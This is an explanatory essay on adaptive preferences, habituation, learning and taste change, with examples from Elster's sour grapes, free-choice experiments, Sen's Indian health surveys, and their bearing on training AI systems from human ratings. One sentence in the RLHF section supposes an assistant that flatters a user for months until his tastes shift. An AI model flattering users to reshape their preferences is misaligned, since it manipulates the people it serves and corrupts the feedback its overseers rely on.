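# Adaptive preferences, hedonic adaptation, learning and changes of taste: how to tell them apart, and when human feedback can be trusted

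## Four kinds of change behind the same satisfied answer

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more. Decision theory, the study of how rational people choose, assumed for most of its history that preferences don't change. The field has taken preference change seriously only in recent years, as *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) recounts. Psychologists and economists who study wellbeing encountered a related problem. People who dislike some circumstance often report, months or years later, that they are content with it, and that report is hard to interpret.

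At least four processes can lie behind the same satisfied answer. An *adaptive preference* is one that formed or changed because the alternatives were out of reach. In *hedonic adaptation*, or habituation, a pleasant or unpleasant feeling fades under continued exposure, though the person's preferences may stay the same. *Learning*, through new information or experience of the options, changes what someone prefers but not what she ultimately cares about. A *change of taste* alters what she ultimately cares about or enjoys, and neither new information nor a loss of options explains it. The difference matters to anyone who uses contentment as a guide to what people want, including health economists and developers who train AI systems partly on people's ratings and choices.

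Suppose an AI assistant used to give long answers but, after an update, gives only short ones. Four users each rate it 4 out of 10 in the week of the change and 7 out of 10 six months later. Anna has stopped wanting long answers because she can't have them. Bernard still prefers long answers, but he has got used to the loss and it no longer irritates him. Carla has checked the short answers against other sources and found that they contain nearly all the same facts. David has simply come to like brevity.

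### What moves in each case

Four symbols are enough to describe the differences between these people. *F* is the feasible set, the options a person can get or believes she can get. *p* is her beliefs, expressed as probabilities. *u* is her ranking of outcomes by what she ultimately cares about, with numbers for how much better one outcome is than another. She ranks options by their expected utility, which is the average of *u* over an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under *p*. *h* is the response function, which turns a person's situation into a level of satisfaction, felt or reported.

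In an invented example, each user loses 2 points to tedium when reading a long answer and 10 points when an answer leaves out a fact they need. Long answers never leave out a needed fact. In the first week, all four users believe that short answers do so four times in ten, so a short answer is worth 0.4 × −10 = −4 to them, a long one is worth −2, and they prefer long answers. But they are getting short ones, and if *h* is a crude rule that adds 8 to the worth of whatever the user is getting, all four give a rating of −4 + 8 = 4.

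| | Believed chance that a short answer omits a needed fact (*p*) | Cost of missing it (*u*) | Pleasure in brevity (*u*) | Worth of a short answer | Response rule (*h*) | Rating | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, first week | 40% | 10 | 0 | −4 | add 8 | 4 | long |
| Anna, six months on | 40% | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | add 8 | 7 | short |
| Bernard, six months on | 40% | 10 | 0 | −4 | add 11 | 7 | long |
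| Carla, six months on | 10% | 10 | 0 | −1 | add 8 | 7 | short |
| David, six months on | 40% | 10 | 3 | −1 | add 8 | 7 | short |

*F* has no column because it shrank for everyone in the same way. Only in Anna's case did the shrinking cause the change. She minds missing a fact less than she used to because long answers are gone; had they stayed available, her *u* would not have changed. This effect of *F* on *u* makes her preference adaptive, in the sense that the philosopher Jon Elster made famous with Aesop's fox and the grapes. It also breaks a rule that the economist Ken Binmore named after Aesop and that Strohmaier and Messerli discuss: preferences, beliefs and judgments of feasibility should all be independent of one another.

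A change in *F* can also change *p*. In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), Breakey distinguishes the person who gives up a hopeless desire because it makes her unhappy from the fox, who persuades himself that the grapes are sour. The fox has acquired a belief that is probably false and that nothing he observed supports. Anna would be doing the same if she told herself that long answers had always been full of errors. Formal work may have struggled with adaptive preferences partly because *F* can affect either desires or beliefs. In *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, Hill complains that the theories of preference change available when he wrote gave no clear account of adaptive preferences, even though sour grapes seems to be a plain example of preference change.

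In Bernard's case, *u* and *p* are unchanged, and only time and exposure have changed *h*. Fleurbaey, Schokkaert and Decancq (2008), in *What good is happiness?*, give a careful account of how satisfaction and preference can diverge in this way. In their model, a person's satisfaction depends on the life she leads, her ranking of possible lives, and a frame of reference made up of her aspirations, her past and the people she compares herself with. She then reports that satisfaction to a surveyor with some noise, such as her mood that day. (The letter *h* covers both steps.) They compare an average Icelander, with a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of $36,510, with an average inhabitant of Sierra Leone, with 41.8 years and $806. Suppose each has adjusted to their own circumstances and both report the same satisfaction. Both might still strongly prefer the Icelander's life. Calling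 the two lives equally good because the scores match would then overrule their own judgment.

The second way *h* can move is scale recalibration, in which a person's feelings stay the same but she changes what she means by a number. A user who has spent six months trying worse assistants might be as irritated as before and yet say 7, because 4 now means something worse to her. The economist Senik uses this kind of rescaling to help explain why Ukrainians report about the same life satisfaction in surveys as they did before the war.

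Scholars disagree about what follows from habituation. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* collects their responses to the idea that people drift back to a baseline of happiness. Some took it to show that welfare policy is futile, or that it should favour pleasures that don't fade. Others found the idea so counterintuitive, even repugnant, that they blamed the subjective notions of wellbeing it rests on. Bernard's case gives some support to the second view, since he answers 7 but still wants something else as much as ever.

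Carla's case is the one decision theory handles best. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate it with two lottery tickets. Someone is indifferent between them until she learns that the left one is the winner, and then she clearly prefers it. That preference derives from a more fundamental one she already had, for a winning ticket, and her new belief about which ticket wins. Carla's fundamental preference, for the facts, also stayed the same.

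David's *u* has changed, and no belief gives a reason for the change. Information can still trigger a change of taste without giving a reason for it. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, an outgoing person receives a letter with news of a death and no longer wants any company. The news changes her without showing her that parties were a poor means to some end she already had, and her new preference is as fundamental as the old one.

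The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that tastes are stable and the same for everybody, and that apparent changes of taste, like David's, come from changes in circumstances, skill or information. In their view, a heroin addict has always wanted euphoria, but past use has made it harder to produce. A follower of fashion has always wanted social distinction and changes clothes when the old style stops providing it. Stigler and Becker would presumably say that David always wanted something like ease of mind and has become better at getting it from short answers. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* examines how far such explanations can go, and two of its three models hold fundamental desires fixed.

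Strohmaier and Messerli grant that a modeller can usually find some underlying good and some set of beliefs that explain the change without altering *u*. But they object that these extra assumptions can easily be as ad hoc as the change of taste they replace, and that they attribute an implausible number of beliefs about finely described options to the person. They add that insisting on fixed tastes looks perverse when we know how the change was caused, as with a drug that acts on the brain. These objections seem right. Still, choices alone will not settle whether someone is a Carla or a David, since a modeller can account for the same choices by changing either *u* or the beliefs.

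### Ratings and comparisons

A rating is a single number that depends on *u*, *p* and *h* together. Here, two ratings six months apart differ by three points, and a change in any one of the three could account for the whole difference. More frequent ratings or a finer scale wouldn't show which of them changed, because each rating would still depend on all three.

A comparison has one advantage, which is that *h* does not affect the answer. We could ask the four users whether they would rather have long or short answers today. Bernard's old rule rated a long answer 6 and a short one 4, and his new rule would rate them 9 and 7. Any rule that gives better things higher numbers preserves their order, so he still answers "long", and the mismatch between that answer and his contented 7 reveals the habituation. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience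 utility*, describe the same pattern among patients with serious chronic conditions, who report nearly normal moods but would give up part of their remaining lives to be rid of the condition.

Anna, Carla and David all answer "short". Their preferences really have flipped, and the comparison records the flip but not its cause. Telling the three apart would require changing what they know or which answers they can get. If all three saw good evidence that short answers omit a needed fact four times in ten, Carla would switch back, but Anna and David, who already believed this, would not. If long answers came back for good, Anna may want them again, while David should still prefer short ones.

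Even the comparison is less reliable than this arithmetic suggests. Breakey describes people who work up a distaste for something they can't have, dwell on its defects, and drop the distaste as soon as the thing becomes available. If Anna were like this, she would never have stopped wanting long answers, and she would say "short" to a hypothetical question but "long" to a real offer. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than its mortality rate, though the probabilities are identical. They add that people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, to rate or to name a price.

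### How feedback trains an AI system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of turning such answers into the behaviour of an AI system, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three parts. First, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. They can also rate a single reply, but comparing is often easier and more reliable, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as extra data. Next, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score *r*. The usual formula, published by the statisticians Bradley and Terry in 1952, sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent of comparisons should favour it.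 Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

This procedure usually treats preferences as fixed. The score *r* depends only on the request and the reply, not on the date, the alternatives the person had, or what she believed when she chose. According to *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a central premise of RLHF is that people can give stable judgments of a reply on the spot. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) objects that developers often rely on preferences from a single session, which may not predict what the same person decides later. The theorem that justifies reducing preferences to a single number requires them to satisfy several conditions, and in Lambert's view essentially none of these hold in RLHF, where preferences drift during and after labelling.

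The comparisons that Anna, Carla and David make all raise the score of short answers by the same amount. Bernard's comparison lowers it, but if the developers collect only a rating from him, they will mistake his 7 for approval of an assistant he would gladly exchange. The value of one of the letters can also change in less than six months. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers labellers who must choose between a quick route that demands great skill from an AI agent and a slower, safer one. The better choice depends on how capable the agent will be after training. Priming people to hold different beliefs about this shifted their reported preferences by a statistically significant margin. Their *p* had changed, even if they cared about the same things as before, and a reward model fitted to their choices would have captured the shift as a change in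 which route people value more.

### A cause and a verdict

Real people seldom fit just one row of the table. Suppose Anna gives up on long answers in the third week. Because she no longer resents the short ones, she starts to read them properly and finds more in them than she expected. By the sixth month her irritation has faded and she rather enjoys the pace. She has gone through all four changes, each contributing to the next, and she reports a 7. Laboratory studies show a similar mixture on a small scale. People who have just made a choice tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. According to the research that Kanwal and Tran review, this happens most when their preferences were already weak or uncertain, partly because choosing teaches them something about what they like.

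"Adaptive" describes how a preference came about, so it takes a separate argument to show that the adaptive part of the mixture is untrustworthy. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster's notion refers only to a process and involves no standard of wellbeing. The philosopher Serene Khader includes such a standard in her definition, counting a preference as adaptive only if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing and arose under conditions that were bad for that flourishing. Anna's preference is adaptive by Elster's definition but almost certainly not by Khader's, because basic flourishing doesn't depend on long answers from a chatbot.

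Breakey goes further and defends many adaptive preferences. At some point in childhood, most people stopped wishing they could fly, because they couldn't, and they are better off for it. Giving up a desire that brings only frustration can be a sensible way to pursue happiness, and a person who reflected on having done so would often endorse it. Nor does a bad origin by itself discredit a preference. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her into tennis as a child in the hope of making a fortune. Now an adult and free of them, she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her.

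The other kinds of change don't guarantee a trustworthy answer either. Carla's source might have been wrong. David might have developed his new taste because an assistant flattered him for months by praising him for being concise, in which case it is fair to ask whether others should respect that taste as his own.

Breakey limits his defence in one way. An adaptive preference gives good reason to respect what a person wants for herself, but little reason to decide what other people may have, because the preference made sense in her situation and theirs may differ. By that reasoning, a developer can justifiably keep Anna's answers short, but her 7 gives little reason to withhold long answers from new users, who haven't yet had to give anything up.

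## The fox and the grapes: preferences that shrink to fit what is available

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox fails to reach ripe grapes high on a vine and walks away saying they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, built an argument about justice on this story. He challenged every variety of utilitarianism that tells a society to choose whichever arrangement best satisfies people's wants, and he returned to the argument in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

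The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was already convinced that he wouldn't get them. A utilitarian official deciding whether to let him have them would see no loss in refusing, but would be justifying the exclusion with a preference that the exclusion produced. If the grapes had hung low and the blackberries had grown out of reach, the fox might have scorned the blackberries instead, and the official could have withheld those with the same excuse. The fox's contentment can't help anyone choose between the two arrangements if he would have been content with either once it was in place.

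The argument removes one justification for keeping the grapes from the fox, though others may remain, such as a shortage of grapes. It doesn't imply that he is miserable or that the grapes would make him happier. Elster also presents the fox more sympathetically, opening his chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, in which the poet ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. Alongside it, he quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who remarks that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had reached it by seeing through the illusion of desire instead of deceiving himself about the grapes.

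Whether the fox's dislike of the grapes should count depends on what caused it. If he had eaten one and spat it out, his dislike would be a good reason to give the bunch to somebody else. So Elster needed a way to tell adaptation from other kinds of preference change.

### Habit, learning and planning

Mongin (1991), a long commentary on Elster's work, sets out Elster's classification of preference changes. Adaptive changes bring what a person wants closer to what she can get, while counteradaptive changes move the two further apart, as when the grass looks greener on the other side of the fence. Either kind of change may or may not reverse.

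Adaptation differs from learning in being reversible. An adaptive preference exists because an option is out of reach, so the old preference should return when the option does. If the vine is lowered, the fox should want the grapes again. A fox who has tasted a sour grape, however, will still know that it was sour. In the notation used for the four chatbot users, restoring *F* undoes a change in *u* that the smaller *F* was sustaining, but it doesn't erase anything from *p*.

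Habit is also irreversible, and from the outside it looks a lot like learning. Mongin gives the example of a farmer who once worked in the city and returns, full of nostalgia, to the countryside. He may be an informed man who has tried both lives, or he may be something like an addict. Elster resorted to the idea of a divided self to tell habit from learning. Mongin finds that idea relevant but sketchy, and at odds with Elster's initial notion of rationality as mere consistency.

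The reversibility test is also easy to run badly. Elster describes a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London, and in London whenever he is in Paris, and calls this a counteradaptive preference. Mongin objects that only the man's location changes, not his options, because he can leave either city at any time. The fox's case depends on what he can reach, so the test has to vary only that. If a developer gives Anna her long answers back and waits a month before asking which kind she prefers, a switch to "long" might mean that she had adapted to their absence, but it might equally come from a month of reading them. Asking her on the first day, once she believes that they are back for good, would be a cleaner test.

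Elster proposed two more formal signs that a person's wants are her own, or *autonomous*. One is that her favourite option is something she can't have, since adaptation would have got rid of such a want. The other is that her ranking of two options doesn't flip when the feasible set changes. Mongin shows that the two signs can conflict, using Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution. Call pre-industrial life *x*, the industrial society that followed *y*, and a fairer industrial society *z*. People living in *y* begin to think about *z*, which makes *y* look worse. Elster counts this as a gain in autonomy, because people now want something they can't have. But in his example their ranking of *x* and *y* has also reversed, so the second sign is missing. Mongin also finds it odd to assume that people before the Industrial Revolution ranked *y* at all, since they would have had to foresee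 it.

Whether people change their wants deliberately matters more to the moral argument. Elster did not object to Stoics and Buddhists, who set out to want less. He called this *character planning*, reshaping one's wants to fit one's possibilities, and expected it to differ from adaptation in two observable ways. People who adapt would tend to turn against what they can't have more strongly than they need to, while planners could match their wants to their possibilities exactly. People who adapt would also tend to think less of what is out of reach, while planners would tend to think more of what is available.

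Mongin doubts that anyone could use these signs as they stand. Ordinary utility theory has no absolute zero, so thinking less of the grapes and thinking more of the blackberries may be equivalent in it. The conjecture about overshooting is more promising, but Elster did not test it, and real cases mix the two processes. For example, a soldier asks to be posted to the front, hoping that battle will make him brave. If he becomes excessively indifferent to danger, he has both planned his character and overshot.

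### Hidden causes

Elster condemns adaptation but approves of planning, even though both fit a person's wants to her options, so he needs a sharp distinction between them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three versions of this distinction in Elster's text and argues that none of them works.

In one passage Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with the conscious engineering of desires. But conscious engineering has causes too. Unless a Stoic who deliberately changes his desires escapes physical determinism, which Elster never argues, causation can't distinguish him from the fox.

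Elsewhere Elster writes that adaptation happens behind the person's back, which suggests that the problem is that it is unconscious. Colburn replies that most preferences form that way. Hardly anyone decides to become hungry before lunch or sleepy at night, and a theory that treated these desires as threats to autonomy would be far too strict.

The most promising version separates preferences shaped by *drives* from those shaped by *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what to prefer. (Some researchers have since proposed meta-preferences as a rule for AI systems that influence their users.) This distinction fits a well-known theory, which Gerald Dworkin developed from Harry Frankfurt's work, that people are autonomous when they can reflect on their wants and accept or change them in the light of higher-order ones. But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman gave an example that is hard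 for it to handle. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she also wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If she suppresses her dislike of the dishes, a meta-preference has shaped a lower one, so the change counts as character planning. Yet her wish to be obedient may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers little to independent women. Colburn thinks that only psychological investigation could tell us whether it is, but the distinction settles the matter by definition. It also fails in the opposite kind of case. Someone who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more of it. Her hunger drives the change, but it is clearly character planning.

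The philosopher Luc Bovens instead distinguished adaptation from character planning by the content of the preferences a person ends up with. In his account, someone who adapts changes her ranking of a particular thing without rethinking what makes things of that type desirable, whereas someone who plans her character can adjust her reasons as well. The fox fits this account because he still likes sweet grapes and has only turned against this bunch. Colburn sets the proposal aside, agreeing with an earlier critic that its focus on content is misplaced and misses some forms of adaptation. One such case would be a fox who convinces himself that all red grapes are sour, since he has changed his mind about a whole type of grape but is still adapting.

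Colburn's own answer starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she thinks about them. Her thinking must also be independent, which rules out what he calls covert influence. An influence is covert when it explains her preference only as long as she doesn't know about it. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. They may put this down to the virtues of ice cream, but they could not sincerely give "because of the frames" as their whole reason. A viewer who learns about the frames may still want ice cream, but the frames will no longer explain her preference, because she will either find another reason for it or regard it as not really her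 own.

The fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knew that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. A Stoic knows all along why he is giving something up, and knowing the reason doesn't stop him. Colburn notes that even a Stoic who fails at this and hires an expert to persuade him secretly is planning his character, because he knowingly chose to hire the expert.

This improves on Elster's account by explaining what is wrong with the fox without condemning hunger or sleep. But Colburn also maintains that adaptation is *always* covert, which seems too strong. Suppose poor eyesight ruled out a career as a pilot for a woman, and over the years she stopped wanting one without noticing why. If a friend pointed out the reason, she might well agree and be no keener on flying than before. Her preference is adaptive in the usual sense, because it arose from an option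 being closed. But she merely hadn't noticed the cause, and by Colburn's own standard that isn't enough to make it covert. His test seems better at distinguishing troubling adaptations from harmless ones than at distinguishing adaptation from planning.

Openness doesn't settle everything either. Colburn mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry about self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically few options openly and deliberately gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Colburn replies that planning *can* support autonomy but need not, and he concedes that his whole account won't appeal to anyone who understands autonomy differently or doesn't value it.

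### Endorsement and false belief

According to Breakey, the philosopher Donald Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational, whatever its origin, if the person would endorse it after examining it. It is enough that she could keep the preference autonomously, even if she didn't acquire it that way. Breakey expects that most people who have given up a hopeless desire would endorse their new preference, because nearly everyone counts their own happiness among their goals, though an ambition could lead someone to reject it.

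Whether the fox's preference passes Bruckner's test depends on how much he reflects. It passes if he consults only his current beliefs, because he believes the grapes are sour and concludes that he is right not to want them. It fails if he also asks how he knows they are sour. The test needs to require some intermediate level of reflection, because almost any preference would pass if it required very little, and no real person could meet a standard of full information about every alternative.

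Breakey leans towards the informed end. He cites the Stoic Epictetus, who observed that men flattered girls from the age of fourteen, and that the girls, seeing that men valued them only for giving pleasure, put all their hopes in adornment. Breakey thinks this adaptation went wrong because the girls didn't know what else might have made them happy, or how short-lived this source of happiness would be, and wouldn't have endorsed the preference if they had. Friedman's obedient wife is a harder case, because she endorses her wish for obedience and it isn't obvious that more facts would change her mind. Some philosophers respond to such cases by asking whether what a person prefers is good for her rather than how the preference arose.

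Breakey faults the fox only for his unfounded belief about the grapes. He calls simply dropping a hopeless desire Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. The desire must really go away, and the person must be aware, at some level, that she isn't getting what she wants and has no reason to expect improvement. She doesn't need a Stoic's training, since telling oneself to get over a former lover counts, and so does a change that happens with hardly any reflection. This is Breakey's main disagreement with Colburn, because Breakey sees a range of cases between the fox and the Stoic and thinks most of them are reasonable.

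Breakey gives four reasons why a person is better off without a hopeless desire. She avoids the disappointment of failing, and the fear and stress of wanting something outside her control. She is also rid of the nagging discomfort that some desires cause in themselves, and the desire no longer competes with others that she could satisfy. A person who has merely resigned herself gets none of these benefits. She wants the thing as much as ever, but has learned from experience that nothing she does will help, or from other people that her wishes don't count. Breakey argues that many supposed examples of adaptive preferences are really resignation.

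Breakey's diagnosis of the fox is open to challenge because the fable allows another reading. Perhaps the fox has no false belief about how acidic the grapes are, but has come to dislike that much acidity. He would then have made no factual mistake for Breakey to correct. Colburn might still object to the new distaste if it would disappear once the fox understood its cause.

### Four foxes

Applying the tests to several foxes that all now leave the grapes alone shows more clearly where the tests give different results. In the table, "suspect" means the test gives a reason to distrust the preference.

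| | Decides without evidence that the grapes are sour | Lets go of a hopeless wish | Tastes a fallen grape and finds it sour | Loses his taste for sweet fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility (Elster) | suspect | suspect if the wish returns with the grapes | clear | clear |
| Hidden cause (Colburn) | suspect | clear | clear | clear, unless the cause works only in secret |
| Endorsement (Bruckner) | suspect if he checks his evidence | clear | clear | suspect if he dislikes the change |
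| Unsupported belief (Breakey) | suspect | clear | clear | clear |

Ordinary learning usually passes every test. But suppose the fox finds out that a dog guards the vine, and goes off to eat blackberries. When the dog dies, he wants the grapes again. He has only responded sensibly to the facts, but a careless observer would call his preference adaptive because it reversed once the grapes were safe to take. Or suppose a rival fox plants a rotten grape under the vine for him to taste. He has learned from experience, in a way, but the trick explains his preference only while he doesn't know about it, so the preference fails Colburn's test.

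Changes of taste do worst on Bruckner's test. A fox who comes to love fermented fruit may wish he hadn't, and would then refuse to endorse the taste even though no one restricted his options. That seems the right result for an unwelcome craving, but it means failing the test is not a sign of adaptation. Fewer tastes fail Colburn's test, though the cinema audience's longing for ice cream does.

Passing the reversibility test can also mislead. A fox who has lived on blackberries for ten years may ignore the grapes out of habit, even when he can reach them. His preference would then pass the test, although he has it only because the grapes were once out of reach. It is therefore safer to treat a reversal as evidence about what caused a preference than to treat the lack of one as proof that the preference is sound.

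### The free-choice experiments

Psychologists have mostly studied a situation similar to the fox's, in which people turn down an option themselves and later report how much they like it. Jack Brehm ran the first experiment of this kind in 1956. In a typical version, a participant ranks fifteen items, such as art prints, and then chooses between two that she ranked close together, often the seventh and the ninth. Afterwards she ranks all fifteen again. The *spread* is the number of places the chosen item has risen plus the number the rejected one has fallen.

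For half a century, experimenters kept finding a positive spread. They usually explained it by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions clash. The rejected print's good points clash with having rejected it, so the participant comes to like it less. For similar reasons, she comes to like the chosen print more. This looks a lot like sour grapes on a small scale.

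The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the method is seriously flawed, because the experiment would produce a positive spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Their argument assumes only that people's rankings and choices both partly reflect their preferences, and that the rankings contain some error.

An invented example shows how this happens. A woman's true liking for two posters is 6 and 8 throughout, but each rating she gives is randomly one point too high or one point too low. In the first round she happens to rate both posters 7, so the experimenter picks them as a well-matched pair. She then chooses between them, and three times out of four she takes the one she truly likes more. In the second round her errors average out, so the posters score 6 and 8 on average. If she took the better poster,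 the chosen one has gone up by 1 and the rejected one down by 1. The spread, which is the chosen poster's change minus the rejected one's, is then 2. If she took the worse one, the spread is −2. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1. The experimenter would report that choosing had pushed the posters one point apart, although her liking for them had not changed.

When someone chooses between two posters they rated equally, their rating of the chosen one was probably too low. An experimenter who then sorts the posters into "chosen" and "rejected" is separating them by a difference that was there from the start, but he attributes it to the choice. A developer would run into the same problem by letting users pick between two assistants they had rated equally and then surveying them again.

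Chen and Risen found the same flaw in a study of four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. The researchers took three items that a child or monkey seemed to like equally, offered a choice between two of them, and then offered the rejected item against the third. The children picked the rejected item only 37 per cent of the time. The researchers reasoned that the figure should have been 50 per cent if the children's preferences hadn't changed. But suppose a child has at least slight preferences among the items, A, B and C. Once she has chosen A over B, three of the six possible rankings remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of those three, so she should pick B over C only about a third of the time, even if rejecting B had no effect on her preferences.

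To measure the artefact directly, Chen and Risen changed the order of events. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh and ninth prints before the second ranking, as usual, and the other half chose after it. The average spread was 2.20 places for the usual group and 1.75 for the group who hadn't yet chosen, and the difference was not statistically significant. The spread in the second group can't have come from justifying a decision, because those students didn't know they would have to make one.

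In the traditional analysis, many earlier researchers dropped any participant who chose the item she had ranked lower, but kept everyone in the comparison group because they never learned what those people would have chosen. When Chen and Risen analysed their own data this way, it appeared to show a statistically significant effect of choice (p = 0.046).

The students may have felt little need to justify their choice, since they had only a small chance of receiving the print they chose. In a second experiment, with 100 students, Chen and Risen promised everyone the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards (p = 0.06). This suggests a real effect, but about half of the 1.94 places that an older study would have reported came from the artefact.

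### What remains without the artefact

Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the procedure with true preferences that never changed. The ratings of chosen and rejected items still spread apart, clearly after difficult choices and barely noticeably after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts this pattern, and researchers had long taken it as support for the theory. The experimenter learns almost nothing new from an easy choice, such as one between a poster rated 9 and one rated 3, so the artefact is small.

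Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem behind Chen and Risen's critique is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered. The error matters for stating precisely when the artefact must arise. The older experiments are still open to the critique, because students who hadn't yet chosen did produce a spread.

A better reply is to use designs in which a choice carries no information about what the person likes. Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that they were told would flash on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen showed only nonsense strings of letters, so the choices could not reflect anyone's taste. In the poster example, this is equivalent to picking the better poster half the time, which makes the artefact 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. People's ratings of the destinations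 they thought they had chosen still rose. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, a technique in which the experimenter misleads people about which option they picked, and also concluded that choices can affect later preferences. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), another response to the critique, states its conclusion in its title.

The effect that remains after correcting for the artefact is much smaller than psychologists used to think. Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that dealt properly with the artefact and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had estimated it at 0.61. If the spreads follow a bell curve, the average chooser shows more spread than about 73 per cent of the comparison group when the effect is 0.61, and about 60 per cent when it is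 0.26. The true effect could well be smaller or larger than 0.26, because there were only four experiments and some of their individual results reached significance only on the more lenient one-tailed test.

Even this modest effect supports a somewhat different claim from Elster's, because the people in these experiments gave something up by choosing something else, whereas the fox couldn't reach the grapes. The fox is more like the participants in the control groups, for whom someone or something else made the decision, and in those groups the effect seems to vanish. When a computer picked the destinations in Sharot and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings didn't change. In the study of children and monkeys, some children received an item at random instead of choosing it. In 53 per cent of cases they later picked the item they had missed, almost exactly what indifference would predict.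 The comparison with the fox is imperfect, though, because he was starving, while a four-year-old who misses out on a sticker has lost very little and may not have wanted it much.

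## Deprived women who reported good health: satisfaction under injustice

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar worry about contented people, using survey data instead of a fable. His best-known example comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked villagers about their health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The results appeared in Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949). *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) repeats the figures Sen made famous: 48.5 per cent of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows.

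Sen thought it would be a mistake for health officials to prioritise widowers over widows on the basis of these answers, because women's low standing in the family had accustomed them to less food and worse health. Begon adds that malnutrition was more common among the widows.

The comparison is famous, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. It reveals under-reporting only if the widows were at least as ill as the widowers, and they may not have been. Healthy widowers could remarry and so leave the group, whereas custom discouraged many Hindu widows from remarrying. Wives were also usually younger than their husbands. Both facts would tend to leave the widowers older and frailer. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, finds clear evidence that Indian women under 35 had higher mortality than men of that age, but many widows were older.

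Deaths in the famine don't settle the matter either. One survey reported more deaths among men, but the interviewers questioned people receiving cooked food, who were disproportionately women. A woman usually has more male than female relatives in her immediate family to lose. According to Sen's more complete data, the balance of deaths between the sexes was about the same as in normal years.

Still, differences in age and remarriage can hardly explain a ratio of nineteen to one. The widows' figure is also hard to believe on its own, since it would mean that only one widow in forty was in less than good health a year after a famine.

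### Kerala and Bihar

In *Health*, an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ*, Sen (2002) contrasts the "internal" view of health, based on the patient's own perceptions, with the "external" view of doctors. Kerala, in southern India, had the country's highest literacy and longest life expectancy, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, which had very poor schools and clinics, had the lowest rate of reported illness. For each disease compared, Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen's explanation is that people with education and medical care learn to recognise their illnesses, while people without education and care assume that treatable conditions are natural.

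The pattern has lasted. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, used national surveys to rank the states by rate of illness. In 1973–74, rural Kerala had almost twice the national rate of new illness. In 2014 it still ranked first, and Bihar was still among the bottom five. The order reversed when they ranked states by how long each illness lasted, with Kerala near the bottom and a group of poor northern states that includes Bihar at the top. This could be because people in Bihar count only serious illnesses as illness, but untreated illnesses also last longer.

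Some of Kerala's excess in reported illness is probably real. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a 2002 analysis by Dilip, in which the odds of reporting an illness were more than four times as high for Keralans over 60 as for younger adults. Because Keralans live long, the state has more old people to fall ill. But Dilip also found that the best-off Keralans were 41 per cent more likely to report an illness than the worst-off, which is what Sen would expect. Dilip suspected that easier access to care was creating artificial differences between groups.

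### When poorer people report worse health

In *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, Subramanian and colleagues (2009) found that the least educated Indians reported more illness than the better educated in three national surveys from 1995 to 2004. People without formal education had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting any of the listed conditions that better-educated people had. They were also about two and a half times as likely as people who had gone beyond secondary school to say they had been sick in the past fifteen days. If deprivation generally made people overlook their illnesses, the least educated might have reported the least illness.

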